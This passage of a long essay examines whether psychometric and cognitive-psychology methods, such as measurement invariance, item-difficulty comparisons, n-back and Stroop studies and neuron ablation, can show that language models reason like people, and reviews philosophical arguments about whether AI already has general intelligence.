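The scores may also fail to predict what models do. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2026) compared models' scores on tests of sexism, racism and morality with their behaviour in realistic tasks. The scores didn't match the behaviour, and some correlations were negative. A company that chose the model that scored as less sexist might get the one that behaves worse.

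### Ability tests

None of this shows that ability tests fail in the same way, since agreeing with everything doesn't help a model solve a matrix problem. But leaked answers are mainly a problem for ability tests. Evidence about ability has to come from these tests, and there is much less of it.

On the first level, the most relevant result comes from *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, where the hierarchy of abilities found in people didn't fit the scores of 591 models. But the researchers had no human scores on the same 12 tests, so they couldn't check whether the hierarchy would have fitted people any better.

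More researchers have compared which questions people and models find hard. If a question is invariant, meaning it works the same way in both groups, it should be about as difficult for a model as for an equally able person. The questions most people get wrong should therefore be the ones models tend to get wrong too. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026), which reviews attempts to try out new exam questions on models instead of students, says that the order of difficulty for models can largely match the order for people. The match varies widely between subjects and tests. Smaller models sometimes match people better than larger ones, perhaps because they make more mistakes.

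Models are not very good at estimating how hard people will find a question. *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (2026) compared models' estimates with the real difficulty of questions from Brazil's national exam. Correlations of 0.27 and 0.29 were among its better results. But this tests how well a model can predict students' difficulty, and a model could do that badly while still tending to get the same questions wrong as students do.

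The most direct evidence comes from *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, by Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues. They gave six chatbots a 22-question chemistry test and the 40-question mathematical part of a university entrance exam, both of which students in Israel had taken. Three were recent models at the time (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet), and the others were earlier models from the same companies. Each chatbot took each test 20 times.

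Ten of the 40 entrance exam questions and ten of the 22 chemistry questions showed DIF. To see how many of these might be false alarms, the researchers replaced the chatbots with random groups of students and repeated the analysis 50 times. They got no false alarms on the entrance exam. On the chemistry test, three questions repeatedly gave false alarms, and one of those was among the ten chemistry questions that had shown DIF.

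The students and chatbots had similar overall results in chemistry, averaging 71% and 76%, but they found different questions difficult. These four all showed DIF:

| What the question requires | Students correct | Chatbots correct |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing that table salt consists of ions, not atoms | 56% | 87% |
| Judging a change of mass across a whole system | 48% | 98% |
| Reading a simplified diagram of a solution | 92% | 48% |
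| Seeing that gas volumes measured under the same conditions can stand for amounts | 78% | 37% |

Across all 22 questions, the students' and chatbots' success rates correlate at about −0.07, so knowing how hard a question was for the students would not have helped predict whether the chatbots could answer it. With so few questions, the true correlation could be moderate in either direction, but it is unlikely to be high.

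Two chemistry experts who examined the questions thought the chatbots did well where wrong options were designed to attract students with common misconceptions. Such a question tests whether a student has overcome the misconception, but a chatbot can answer it correctly without ever having had the misconception. The chatbots did worse where they had to interpret pictures, notice an implication in the wording or carry out a long calculation. A student and a chatbot that both score 16 out of 22 can therefore have quite different strengths.

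This study demonstrates the method well but provides weaker evidence about AI in general. The 120 sets of answers came from only six chatbots from three families. The researchers attached the whole test as a file and asked for a list of final answers, which isn't how students take an exam. They also note that the newer chatbots' training data might have included the questions.

Some of the differences may already be out of date. The chatbots' scores formed two clusters, one for the older versions and one for the newer. The 48% success rate on the diagram question is about what we would expect if the three newer versions usually read the diagram correctly and the three older ones usually didn't. If so, 48% is a poor estimate for either group, and a newer set of models might show much less DIF on that question.

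*LLMs as Math Examinees*, a 2026 conference abstract, proposes a larger study that would give questions from TIMSS, an international school test, to 300 language models and analyse the results for both factors and DIF.

A sample of 300 models would be far better than one of six chatbots, but related models and scores near the ceiling will still be problems for *LLMs as Math Examinees*.

### Why passing would not prove a shared mechanism

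If an ability test passed at all four levels, we could interpret a model's score using human norms, at least for the abilities the test covers. We still wouldn't know whether the model solves the problems the way people do.

Two groups can pass the tests at every level even when very different mechanisms produce their scores. In Thomson's theory, a pool of 10,000 small processes produced the same correlations and loadings as a single general capacity. Suppose people have the single capacity and AI models have the 10,000 processes. If the processes vary along bell curves and the groups' average scores match, the factors, loadings, intercepts and remainders will all be the same in both groups.

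With questionnaires, a model can also reproduce the human pattern by inferring which answers tend to go together in people. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* gave 14 models the answers of 272 real people on one psychological scale and asked them to predict the same people's answers on six others. The models' predictions reproduced the human pattern of correlations between scales, but the correlations were stronger than in people. A model that has learned from text that anxious people tend to sleep badly can use a person's answers about anxiety to predict their answers about sleep, without being anxious itself.

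The difference matters most for tasks outside the battery. If people's scores on the four tests come from one capacity, that capacity may also help them with a fifth task. In the models, the fifth task might depend on processes that none of the four tests used, and we couldn't tell this from the four tests even if the models' results matched people's perfectly.

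## Do people and AI systems solve the same tasks in the same way?

People and AI models could pass every check of measurement invariance and still solve the problems in different ways, so researchers also have to study how each solves them. They can compare errors, track people's eye movements during a test and examine patients with brain damage. In AI models, they can also switch off chosen parts and see which tasks the model then does worse on.

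### What "the same way" can mean

The neuroscientist David Marr argued in 1982 that a full explanation of a system such as the brain needs three levels. The computational level is the problem the system solves. The algorithmic level is the procedure it follows and how it represents information. The implementation level is how the system physically does this, for example with neurons or chips.

A schoolgirl, her father and a calculator can each compute 25 × 36 in a different way. The girl multiplies 25 by 30 and by 6, then adds 750 and 150. Her father notices that 36 is 4 × 9, so he multiplies 25 by 4 to get 100, then by 9 to get 900. The calculator converts both numbers to binary and adds shifted copies of one of them. The girl and her father use different procedures even though they have the same kind of brain, and a computer program could follow the girl's written method without having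 a brain like hers.

Researchers can also disagree about each level separately. *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* (2020) gives the example of language. Researchers dispute what problem language solves (structuring thought or communicating) and whether people understand sentences by building syntax trees, which show how the words group together.

People and language models plainly differ at the physical level, since people use brains and models run on chips. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) points out that researchers know a model's hardware very well but not the procedure it follows, because training adjusts billions of parameters automatically. The dispute is therefore mostly about procedures, which *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) recommends studying with the methods of cognitive psychology.

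Whether a person and an AI system solve a task in the same way depends on how detailed the description of their methods is. A student and an AI model might both work out one rule at a time but remember the rules in different ways. Anyone who claims that two systems share a mechanism should say how closely the mechanisms match, and which errors or failures on other tasks to expect if the claim is true.

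### Comparing errors on thirteen tasks

In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 54 language models text versions of 13 tasks from cognitive psychology. The models were all open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. They came from 23 families and had from 0.36 billion to 141 billion parameters. For each task, the researchers took the human results from an earlier study, mostly from records of individual participants.

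One of the tasks was 2-back, in which the test taker sees letters one at a time and says whether each matches the letter two places earlier. In the sequence R, K, T, R, the last letter is what psychologists call a lure, because it repeats the letter three places back instead of two. Both people and models wrongly answered "match" more often for lures than for other non-matching letters. For those other letters, models made this error 32.8% of the time, compared with 7.1% for people. People answered "match" 37 percentage points more often for true matches than for lures, while the difference for models was 5 points.

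In the usual Stroop task, people see a word such as RED printed in green ink and have to name the ink colour. Conflict between the word and the colour raised people's error rate by 5.1 percentage points and the models' by 37.1. On these conflicting items, models answered with the written word 37.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for people.

| Task and measure | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating digits: forward accuracy minus backward accuracy | 4.7 points | 41.9 points |
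| 2-back: "match" to ordinary letters | 7.1% | 32.8% |
| Remembering letters while checking sums: accuracy | 76.3% | 58.2% |
| Stroop: extra errors with conflict | 5.1 points | 37.1 points |
| Naming a central arrow among others: extra errors with conflict | 5.9 points | 12.5 points |
| Pressing when told not to | 21.4% | 25.4% |
| Learning a word list: words gained per repetition | 1.5 | −0.3 |
| "Recognising" unseen words related to a list | 76.5% | 45.1% |
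| Stories about mistaken beliefs: accuracy | 98.3% | 77.2% |
| Chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one | 71.4% | 57.3% |

The differences for arrows and pressing are small enough that they could be due to which model families the researchers tested. Three tasks are missing from the table. On two of them, remembering who said what and following what one character thinks another thinks, the main measures differed only slightly. On the third, betting on one's own answers, 37 of the 54 models always chose the same bet. When the researchers relabelled the bets, most models kept choosing the same letter, so the bets are weak evidence of the models' confidence.

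Some of these gaps come from converting the tests to text. Models recalled 13.5 of the 16 list words on the first attempt, compared with 7.2 for people, because the list stayed in their input. This left the models little to learn on later attempts. In the text version of the Stroop task, a second word named the colour that would normally be shown in ink. People struggle with the ink version because reading is so practised that it interferes with naming the colour. A model reads both words, so its errors may come more from difficulty working out which one to repeat.

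Some gaps were smaller in larger models, but others were not. Among the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters, the Stroop gap was only 4.3 points (interval −3.1 to 14.2), so these models may be no more distractible than people. Their excess of false "match" answers in 2-back was still 35.1 points, though the interval is very wide (9.5 to 64.4).

The models scored low on confidence mainly because their stated confidence didn't reflect useful information they had about their own accuracy. Hou and colleagues also looked at the probabilities that models gave to each possible answer before choosing one. In the 41 models where they could do this for enough questions, a right answer had a 76% chance of getting a higher probability than a wrong one. These probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than people's stated confidence did.

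The first principal component of the 13 scores captured 39% of the variance and correlated at 0.80 with the logarithm of model size. After controlling for size, it captured 27%. The 39% figure implies that the average correlation between tasks is at most about 0.34, well below the correlations among benchmarks in the studies of AI general factors.

Hou and colleagues also tested whether the psychologists' categories apply to models. They predicted each model family's score on one task from its scores on the other twelve, then added its average score on tasks in the same category, such as working memory, as a predictor. This reduced the error by 3%, which could easily be chance. About 15% of the possible ways of sorting the tasks into groups of the same sizes did at least as well. In simulations with categories as distinct as those in one human sample, the psychologists' grouping nearly always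 beat at least 95% of the alternatives, so the test could detect categories that distinct. However, the human sample covered only five of the tasks, and the difference between it and the models was uncertain.

The comparison has two larger limits. Nobody gave the text versions to people, so the gaps reflect differences between the tasks as well as differences between people and models. The researchers also tested no closed models, such as those from OpenAI and Anthropic, and 51 of their 54 models answered without reasoning first. Only the three that did reason did really well at 2-back. The large excess of errors may therefore be weak evidence about today's leading models.

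### Why models fail at n-back

Errors can mislead if a model has misunderstood the task. An earlier study found that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 did much worse at 2-back and 3-back than at 1-back, and concluded that its working memory held about three items, much like a person's. Hu and Lewis (2024), in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, checked this by having eight models name the letter they were comparing with the current one.

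The weakest models named the right letter every time at 1-back but only 9% to 15% of the time at 2-back. One of them, Qwen 1.5 14B, was doing 1-back throughout the 2-back task, despite instructions and a worked example. A person who made such consistent errors would have misunderstood the task. Gemma 2 27B, whose scores were close to GPT-3.5's, began with the right task but drifted towards 1-back about halfway through. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, named the right letter 99% of the time at 2-back. After examples of increasing difficulty, it judged 85% of letters correctly at 10-back, where answering "different" every time would have scored 67%. GPT-3.5's poor scores were therefore weak evidence of a human-like memory limit.

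Other models understand the task but still get lures wrong. In *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, Gong (2026) examined the internal workings of 15 of them to find out why. A language model doesn't have to remember the letters, because they all stay in its input. At each step, components called attention heads give weights to earlier positions and bring in information from them. A model might fail because its heads give the most weight to the wrong letter, or because other letters interfere with its answer even when the heads give the most weight to the right one.

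The evidence favours interference. When models missed a true match at 2-back, their most important attention heads attended to something other than the matching letter in only 16% of cases. With lures, the heads did attend to the lure, because they detect repeated letters, but the model also had information about that letter's position. A simple classifier using the model's internal activity could tell matches from lures almost perfectly, while the model's answers barely distinguished them.

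Gong then changed the models' internal activity and measured the effect on d′, the distance between a model's responses to matches and non-matches in units of their spread. Making the attention heads focus more sharply raised d′ by only 0.05. Blurring the identity of every letter except the target raised it by 0.60 and helped in 42 of 43 cases. For the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, this raised d′ at 3-back from 1.60 to 3.38, above its normal score at 2-back.

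This resembles a leading explanation of lure errors in people, which is that remembered items compete when a person tries to use one of them. At that level of detail, people and models may share a mechanism. But people also have to keep the letters in mind, and it's impossible to tell from their errors alone whether they retrieved the wrong letter or misused the right one. The mechanism is therefore less certain in people than in models.

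Gong's smallest networks show that similar performance doesn't imply a similar method. A network with a single attention layer also got worse as the task went from 1-back to 6-back, but this was because it had no later step in which to compare two letters. Adding a second layer removed the decline.

The models in Gong's study accepted 4% of ordinary letters as matches at 2-back, compared with 33% in CogBattery. Gong gave the models three solved examples, showed them the correct answers to earlier letters and adjusted for each model's tendency to answer "match". The two studies also tested different models, but the contrast suggests that much of CogBattery's higher rate comes from how researchers set the task rather than from how models compare letters.

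### How people solve matrix problems

Psychologists have a fairly detailed account of how people solve matrix problems. Carpenter, Just and Shell (1990), in *What One Intelligence Test Measures*, gave 12 students 34 problems from Raven's test, recorded their eye movements and asked them to think aloud. All the students worked in small steps. On one easy problem, a typical student looked at 60 places in turn, often going back and forth between neighbouring pictures. The student mentioned the shapes first, then the lines through them and then the shading, with several seconds between each.

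Almost all the problems combine rules of five types. For example, the number of squares may increase along each row, or the first two pictures in a row may add up to the third. The number of rules in a problem, not counting those that keep something constant along a row, accounted for 57% of the variation in error rates between problems. Carpenter and colleagues wrote two computer programs to test their account. FAIRAVEN performed like the median student. BETTERAVEN, which could find more abstract rules and keep track of more goals at once, performed like one of the best.

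If Raven's is hard because people have to keep track of goals, that ability should also matter in tasks that look quite different. The researchers tested this with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. They taught 45 students the solution beforehand, so that the main difficulty was keeping their place in it. The students' errors on the puzzle correlated at 0.77 with their errors on Raven's, and the puzzle errors were most common on moves that required new goals.

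The correlation could have come from any capacity that helps with both tests. The location of the errors is better evidence because it follows from this particular account. Researchers can look for the same pattern in AI models. If a model keeps track of goals as students do, its errors should increase with the number of rules, and its wrong answers should follow some of the rules and break others.

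Haznitrama and colleagues found signs that people and models have different difficulties. In their matrix tests, people did much worse with text (about 44% right) than with pictures, while models generally did better with text. Another task involved searching boxes for hidden tokens while avoiding boxes already ruled out. People scored 0.98 out of 1 when they had a record of earlier moves. Several models scored close to zero on the harder picture version, even with the full record. GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when text accompanied the pictures, although the text added no new information about the boxes. People mainly had trouble remembering, while models had trouble using the information they were shown. Most of the comparisons included only 9 to 11 people, so the size of these differences is very uncertain.

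### What brain damage shows

Brain scans show that a set of regions in the frontal and parietal lobes becomes active during many kinds of difficult tasks. Neuroscientists call this set the multiple-demand network, and some consider it the basis of fluid intelligence. Activity alone doesn't show that a task needs a region, so researchers also study people who have lost part of the network.

In *The multiple-demand system but not the language system supports fluid intelligence*, Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues studied 80 patients with damage to limited areas of the brain. They compared each patient's current fluid intelligence score with an estimate of what it had been before the injury. Patients with more damage to the multiple-demand network tended to have lost more fluid intelligence (a correlation of 0.30), while damage to the language network made no detectable difference. But after the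 researchers allowed for fluid intelligence, only damage to the language network predicted worse verbal fluency, the ability to list words that start with a given letter.

This double pattern is good evidence that the two networks have different functions, and the total amount of damage can't explain it. It also fits evidence that people with severe language loss can still do many kinds of complex reasoning. But a correlation of 0.30 accounts for only 9% of the variance in lost intelligence.

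*Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence* (Cipolotti, Ruffle and colleagues, 2022), a larger study, reached a different conclusion about the multiple-demand network. Its 227 patients and 165 healthy participants attempted 12 Raven's problems. Only patients with frontal damage did worse, especially those with damage on the right. Scores did not depend on whether the damage reached the network or how much of the damage was there.

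The comparison was uneven because only 23 of the 176 patients with brain scans had no damage to the network. The 12 problems also came from the easier practice set, and Carpenter and colleagues note that people can solve several of those by continuing a line or pattern. Neither point fully explains why the extent of the damage didn't matter. Both studies support a role for the frontal lobes in fluid intelligence, but researchers still disagree about the exact network.

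The network doesn't explain every problem in planning or control, even if it is as important as Woolgar and colleagues think. *The relationship between executive functions and fluid intelligence in schizophrenia* reviews studies of patients with frontal lobe disorders. Their loss of fluid intelligence fully explained their poor scores on some standard tests, such as sorting cards by a changing rule, but not their difficulty doing several tasks at once. *Fluid intelligence and naturalistic task impairments after focal brain lesions* (Smith, Pinasco and colleagues, 2022) likewise describes earlier results in which lost fluid intelligence predicted failures on standard tests but not on a more lifelike task.

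### Switching off parts of an AI model

AI researchers can deliberately disable parts of a model, much as an injury can disable parts of a brain. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) did this to six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They used 46 tasks in four domains that rely on different brain networks in people: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning.

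For each task, they wrote pairs of problems that differ in one detail, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They then estimated how much each of the model's neurons, its small computing units, contributes to the difference between the two answers:

contribution of neuron i = (zᵢ − zᵢ′) × sᵢ

Here zᵢ and zᵢ′ are the neuron's activity on the two problems, and sᵢ is how strongly a small change in its activity would affect the answer. The researchers picked the top 0.1% of neurons for each task, replaced their activity and tested the model on the other 45 tasks. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% on tasks in the same domain and 2.5% on tasks in other domains.

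| Domain of the disabled neurons | Fall in the same domain | Fall in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

The models thus have a division of labour, broadly like the brain's, that nobody designed. Tasks in the same domain share vocabulary, which might have produced the same pattern. However, GPT-2, an older and much weaker model that represents the meanings of words but can't do the reasoning tasks, separated only language from the rest. This suggests that shared vocabulary alone doesn't explain the pattern.

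These results are evidence against the idea that one small group of neurons does most of a model's reasoning. They also suggest that models differ from people. Han and colleagues matched formal reasoning to the multiple-demand network in the human brain, which responds to many kinds of hard problem, but disabling the formal reasoning neurons hardly affected performance on the physical and social tasks.

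But the method could easily miss a general component. If a neuron is equally active on both problems in a pair, zᵢ − zᵢ′ is zero and so is its estimated contribution, even if the model couldn't solve either problem without it. For example, a component that keeps track of the instructions might be just as active on 86 + 15 as on 86 + 16. Factor analysis also misses capacities that everyone has to an equal degree. The researchers also left out attention heads, which carried out much of the computation in Gong's n-back experiments.

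Other ways of choosing what to switch off have worked less well. Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, used a method from brain imaging to find the 1% of units that were most active when each of 16 models read stories about false beliefs or did hard sums, then disabled them. Activity was a poor guide to which units a task needs, as it is in the brain. Disabling the most active units generally did no more harm than disabling random ones, and disabling the least active units sometimes did more. Units chosen for arithmetic even affected the false-belief tests more than units chosen for false beliefs.

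A convincing experiment therefore also has to disable random parts for comparison. Gong found that removing the ten most important heads lowered d′ by 0.93, while removing ten random heads from the same layers had no effect.

None of these experiments tested whether training on one task improves performance on another. It should if the training improves a component that both tasks use. In mice, for example, working memory training raised g. Han and colleagues suggest that separate neurons may let a model learn in one domain without damaging what it knows in another. If so, training in one domain might also do little to improve performance in another.

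Transfer alone wouldn't identify the shared component, because training could also teach a model to follow a format or check its answers. Researchers could combine the two methods by training a model on task A, then testing it on task B with and without a given component disabled. If training improves performance on B, and disabling the component removes only that improvement, the improvement probably depended on that component.

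### A design that could tell the difference

Suppose researchers want to know whether a model keeps track of goals in matrix problems as people do. They write several hundred new problems, each with one to four rules, and recruit 200 people and 30 models with separate origins. Participants describe the missing picture themselves, so answer options can't reveal it as they did in RAVEN. They also solve the Tower of Hanoi by a method taught in advance and take a vocabulary test, which requires little tracking of goals. Before each test, they must pass a practice round that shows they understand it.

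The researchers first compare the errors people and models make, checking whether accuracy falls with each added rule and which rules the wrong answers break. They then interfere with how each group solves the problems. People have to remember a string of digits as they work, which takes up working memory. In the models, the researchers use half the problems to find components that track unfinished goals, then disable those components on the other half. For comparison, they also disable equally active components chosen at random. The table gives imaginary results for people and three possible results for a model. Each result is a fall in accuracy in percentage points, and the model's results count only the fall beyond that caused by disabling random components.

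| | People remembering digits | Shared mechanism | Merely similar | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-rule matrices | 2 | 3 | 2 | 14 |
| Four-rule matrices | 20 | 24 | 21 | 15 |
| Tower of Hanoi | 18 | 19 | 1 | 13 |
| Vocabulary | 1 | 1 | 0 | 14 |

If people and the model shared a mechanism, they would show the same pattern of falls. The sizes of the falls needn't match, because remembering digits disrupts people less, and in a different way, than disabling a component disrupts a model. In the "merely similar" column, the model keeps track of goals in matrix problems but uses other components for the Tower of Hanoi. It solves matrices much as people do, but its matrix score is weaker evidence of how well it would do on other tasks. In the last column, performance falls about equally on every task, so the component probably does something more basic, such as reading the question. A model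 that did well with no sign of tracking goals would also count as "neither".

In the final stage, the researchers train one copy of each model on the Tower of Hanoi and another on puzzles in the same format that don't require tracking goals. People practise the same two kinds of puzzle for several weeks. If the mechanism is shared, practice on the Tower of Hanoi should improve performance on four-rule matrices more than on one-rule matrices for both people and models, and disabling the goal components should remove the models' gain. If only the models improve, or if both kinds of practice help equally, the case for a shared mechanism is much weaker, even if their errors matched closely at the start.

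## Can AI show general intelligence without human mechanisms?

The experiment just described might show that a leading model does well on matrix problems and the Tower of Hanoi without keeping track of goals as people do. A sceptic would then say that the model lacks what makes people intelligent. A defender could accept the finding and say that it doesn't matter, because intelligence is what a system can do and different mechanisms can produce the same abilities.

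This reply doesn't use the correlations between human test scores, so doubts about those correlations don't affect it. But its defenders need to say whether any mechanism at all could produce general intelligence, and what counts as evidence that a system can do something.

### Why the mechanism might not matter

Many philosophers are functionalists about the mind. They define a mental state by its causes and effects, whatever it is made of. For example, remembering a dentist's appointment is a state that begins when someone tells you the time and later makes you leave the house. A computer chip could in principle hold a state with the same causes and effects.

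Ned Block, an American philosopher who has doubts about functionalism, gives a good argument in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) for accepting that different mechanisms can produce intelligence. He imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and enjoy our films. Psychologists then discover that Martian minds work quite differently from ours. One species might reason directly in its own language, for instance, while the other first translates sentences into a logical notation. Block says that denying the Martians intelligence for this reason would be "crude human chauvinism".

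### A machine that looks up its answers

Block mainly argues that some mechanisms still don't count as intelligent. He imagines a machine built to pass an hour-long Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. A huge team of programmers lists every possible hour-long typed conversation in which the machine's replies make sense. They might base those replies on what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. During the test, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins like the current one and prints the next line.

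The machine Block imagines can reply sensibly to anything the judge types, but he says it "has the intelligence of a toaster" because all the intelligence in its replies belongs to the programmers. He compares it to a chess player named Jones, who seems brilliant until someone notices that he is playing two grandmasters at once and copying each one's moves against the other.

The argument refutes the view that sensible behaviour is enough for intelligence. It threatens functionalism less, because a functionalist can say that nothing inside the table plays the role of a belief or a memory. It also gives little help to a sceptic who insists on human mechanisms, because Block needs to rule out only one kind of processing and allows that many others may be intelligent. He suggests that the table lacks "richness", which may involve applying abstract principles of learning and problem solving,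 but he admits that he can't say much more.

McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, doubts even the verdict on the lookup table. Programmers often make software faster by storing results in advance. If someone wrote a program that modelled a human mind, an automatic process could in principle convert it into a table that gives the same replies. McDermott argues that anyone who thinks the original program has a mind can't simply dismiss the table. Block could answer that the table copies the program, as Jones copies the grandmasters. Block's view seems more natural, but McDermott's argument makes the comparison with a toaster less obvious.

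### How large would the table be?

Block estimates that about 10¹⁵ English sentences of 20 words make sense. If an hour's conversation has 100 sentences, the number of possible conversations is (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰. The observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculates how long a test such a machine could pass. He assumes that people speak 200 words a minute and that each word carries 5 bits of information, which makes about 16.7 bits a second. The number of possible conversations therefore doubles 16.7 times every second, and a machine that can store N bits runs out after

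t = log₂N ÷ 16.7 seconds

If the whole universe were a memory with one bit in every Planck volume, a tiny unit of volume derived from basic physical constants, N would be about 5 × 10¹⁸³ and t about 37 seconds. Shieber lowers the limit to 27 seconds when he allows for the time signals take to cross the memory. A more realistic memory, a mile in radius with a terabit in each cubic centimetre, would cover 5.6 seconds of conversation. Enlarging it would add little time, because each extra second of conversation requires about 100,000 times as much memory.

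Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible, since he is arguing about the concept of intelligence. Shieber accepts this in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007). He claims only that a real machine that passes a long enough test can't be a lookup table, and he leaves open whether some other objection to the test succeeds. The two positions are compatible. Block is right that behaviour doesn't define intelligence, but Shieber's result can still be used to rule out a complete lookup table when assessing an existing AI system.

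Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, had suggested another way to exclude the table. They held that the task of intelligence is to avoid searches that grow exponentially. Block points out that adding this condition to a definition of intelligence concedes his point, because the condition concerns how a system produces its behaviour. The condition might also exclude people, if human minds only delay this growth long enough to be useful.

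### Memory and new tasks

A system that isn't a complete table could still be a partial one. Block describes a hybrid with a smaller set of stored conversations and some tricks for changing the subject. A language model could be a very sophisticated hybrid like this, because it was trained on millions of documents that contain answers to many questions.

Neural networks can memorise huge sets of examples, since they have learned the answers even when researchers assigned the labels at random. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) therefore suggest assuming that a model merely retrieves answers, then looking for evidence against this. They conclude that models can both retrieve text from their training and flexibly combine patterns to produce something new.

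Success on new tasks is the obvious evidence of general intelligence. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of a multiplication table that goes up to 12 × 12. The table contains the correct answer to every problem it covers but no answer to 13 × 12, which someone who can multiply could work out.

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes an experiment in which a network went from memorising answers to using a general method. Researchers trained it on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, so that 9 + 5 = 2. At first it got every sum in its training data right but did badly on new ones, because it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it had learned a general method and did well on new sums too. The memorised answers then disappeared from the network. Its score on the training sums was perfect before and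 after the change, so the difference showed only in its score on new sums.

Success on a new task is stronger evidence the more the task differs from the old ones. A model that can do 13 × 12 has gone only slightly beyond the multiplication table, while one that wins unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 has gone much further. Such success doesn't show whether the system's method is anything like a person's, but that no longer matters to the defender.

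### The claim that AI already has human-level intelligence

In early 2026, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and his colleagues Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued that AI already has human-level intelligence in a *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear*. They start from a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. Erika Johnson of the University of California reports that they look for breadth across fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and for real competence within each.

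They arrange the evidence in three tiers. The lowest includes basic literacy and ordinary conversation, and the middle includes olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problems in several fields. The highest requires revolutionary discoveries, which few people ever make. They judge that leading language models have already reached the middle tier.

Chen and colleagues' argument relies on treating machines and people alike. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes them as saying that when we check whether other people understand, we don't "peer inside their heads". We infer it from what people say and do. Chen and colleagues also reject requirements that would disqualify some people. For example, people confidently misremember things, so a model's false statements can't by themselves show that it lacks general intelligence. The physicist Stephen Hawking could hardly move,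 so intelligence can't depend on controlling a body.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected in the comments on Daily Nous that we know more about other people than their behaviour. We know that they have human brains and aren't secretly using a phone. He compares this to recognising fruit in a shop. A glance is normally enough, but not if you know that many people have been working hard to make convincing fake fruit. This is a good point, and psychologists discount a score after a hundred hours of practice for a similar reason. It means that an AI system should face harder checks than a person does, but it might still pass them, just as someone who suspects that an apple is fake can cut it open and find that it's real.

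Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, argues that the comparison with people is also unfair because nobody fully understands how the human mind works, whereas engineers know that a language model works by predicting the next piece of text. Since this explains the model's behaviour, he says, there is no need to suppose that it is intelligent. But knowing that developers trained the model to predict text doesn't tell us what procedure it learned for doing so. The network that learned modular addition had the same training goal when it memorised answers as when it worked them out. Vannacci's argument would also count against human intelligence if neuroscientists one day explained all human behaviour in terms of brain cells, yet nobody would then conclude that people had never been intelligent.

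Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus raise a more practical objection in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They say that companies train models for popular benchmarks, and that the models often do worse in slightly different conditions. They cite medical models that became unreliable after minor changes. These models also stayed accurate when researchers removed important information, which suggests that they were using shortcuts. The paper describes another study in which models and people rated news sources similarly, but the models stayed confident when the evidence was thin.

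These are reasons to test models outside benchmarks, and the results could count for or against general intelligence. Some of their examples quickly became dated. They discount AI proofs of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, partly on the grounds that some of those problems stayed open only because few people had worked on them. That objection does not apply to the Navier–Stokes problem, which an AI system solved in September 2026.

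One weakness of the *Nature* comment is that its standard seems to shift. Another Daily Nous commenter, Daniel Story, noticed that the definition refers to human tasks, yet Chen and colleagues call it anthropocentric bias to require a body, which some human tasks need. *Turing cycles* (2026) also criticizes them for slipping from general intelligence to AGI. Tech Policy Press' *The Illusion of AGI or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* rejects the functionalism behind the comment and describes intelligence as an inner state that makes discernment possible, an impulse to raise and settle doubts. A functionalist could accept most of that description because it is about what the state does.

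### Evidence from scores and evidence from work

Much of this dispute is about the difference between inferring an ability from a test score and observing it directly. A score on a matrix reasoning test is evidence of skill at reading contracts only where researchers have found that the two go together. A record of reading contracts well is direct evidence of that skill, so a model that has done many kinds of work well has shown broad ability, whether or not the factors behind human test scores apply to it.

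Direct evidence can support predictions about tasks the model hasn't tried. Suppose a company has 10,000 past projects, tests a model on 100 chosen at random, and finds that it does 41 well. The company can expect the model to do about 41% of the rest well, with a margin of roughly ten percentage points either way. This prediction requires a random sample but no shared factor. The sample doesn't show how the model would do on projects of a different kind.

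The Navier–Stokes proof is direct evidence of very high ability. It shows that the equations for fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026) that about 10,000 OpenAI agents took 88 hours to find it. A computer has checked the proof, and nobody could have looked it up. But we can't tell from the result whether the agents have the ordinary abilities we would take for granted in a person who had found it, how often such a search fails, or how much one agent could do alone.

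Credit for the proof is also disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with a colleague, while OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, part of the achievement reflects his intelligence, as Jones's chess reflected the grandmasters'. It would be only part, though, because human mathematicians who build on one another's ideas still have to find the proof.

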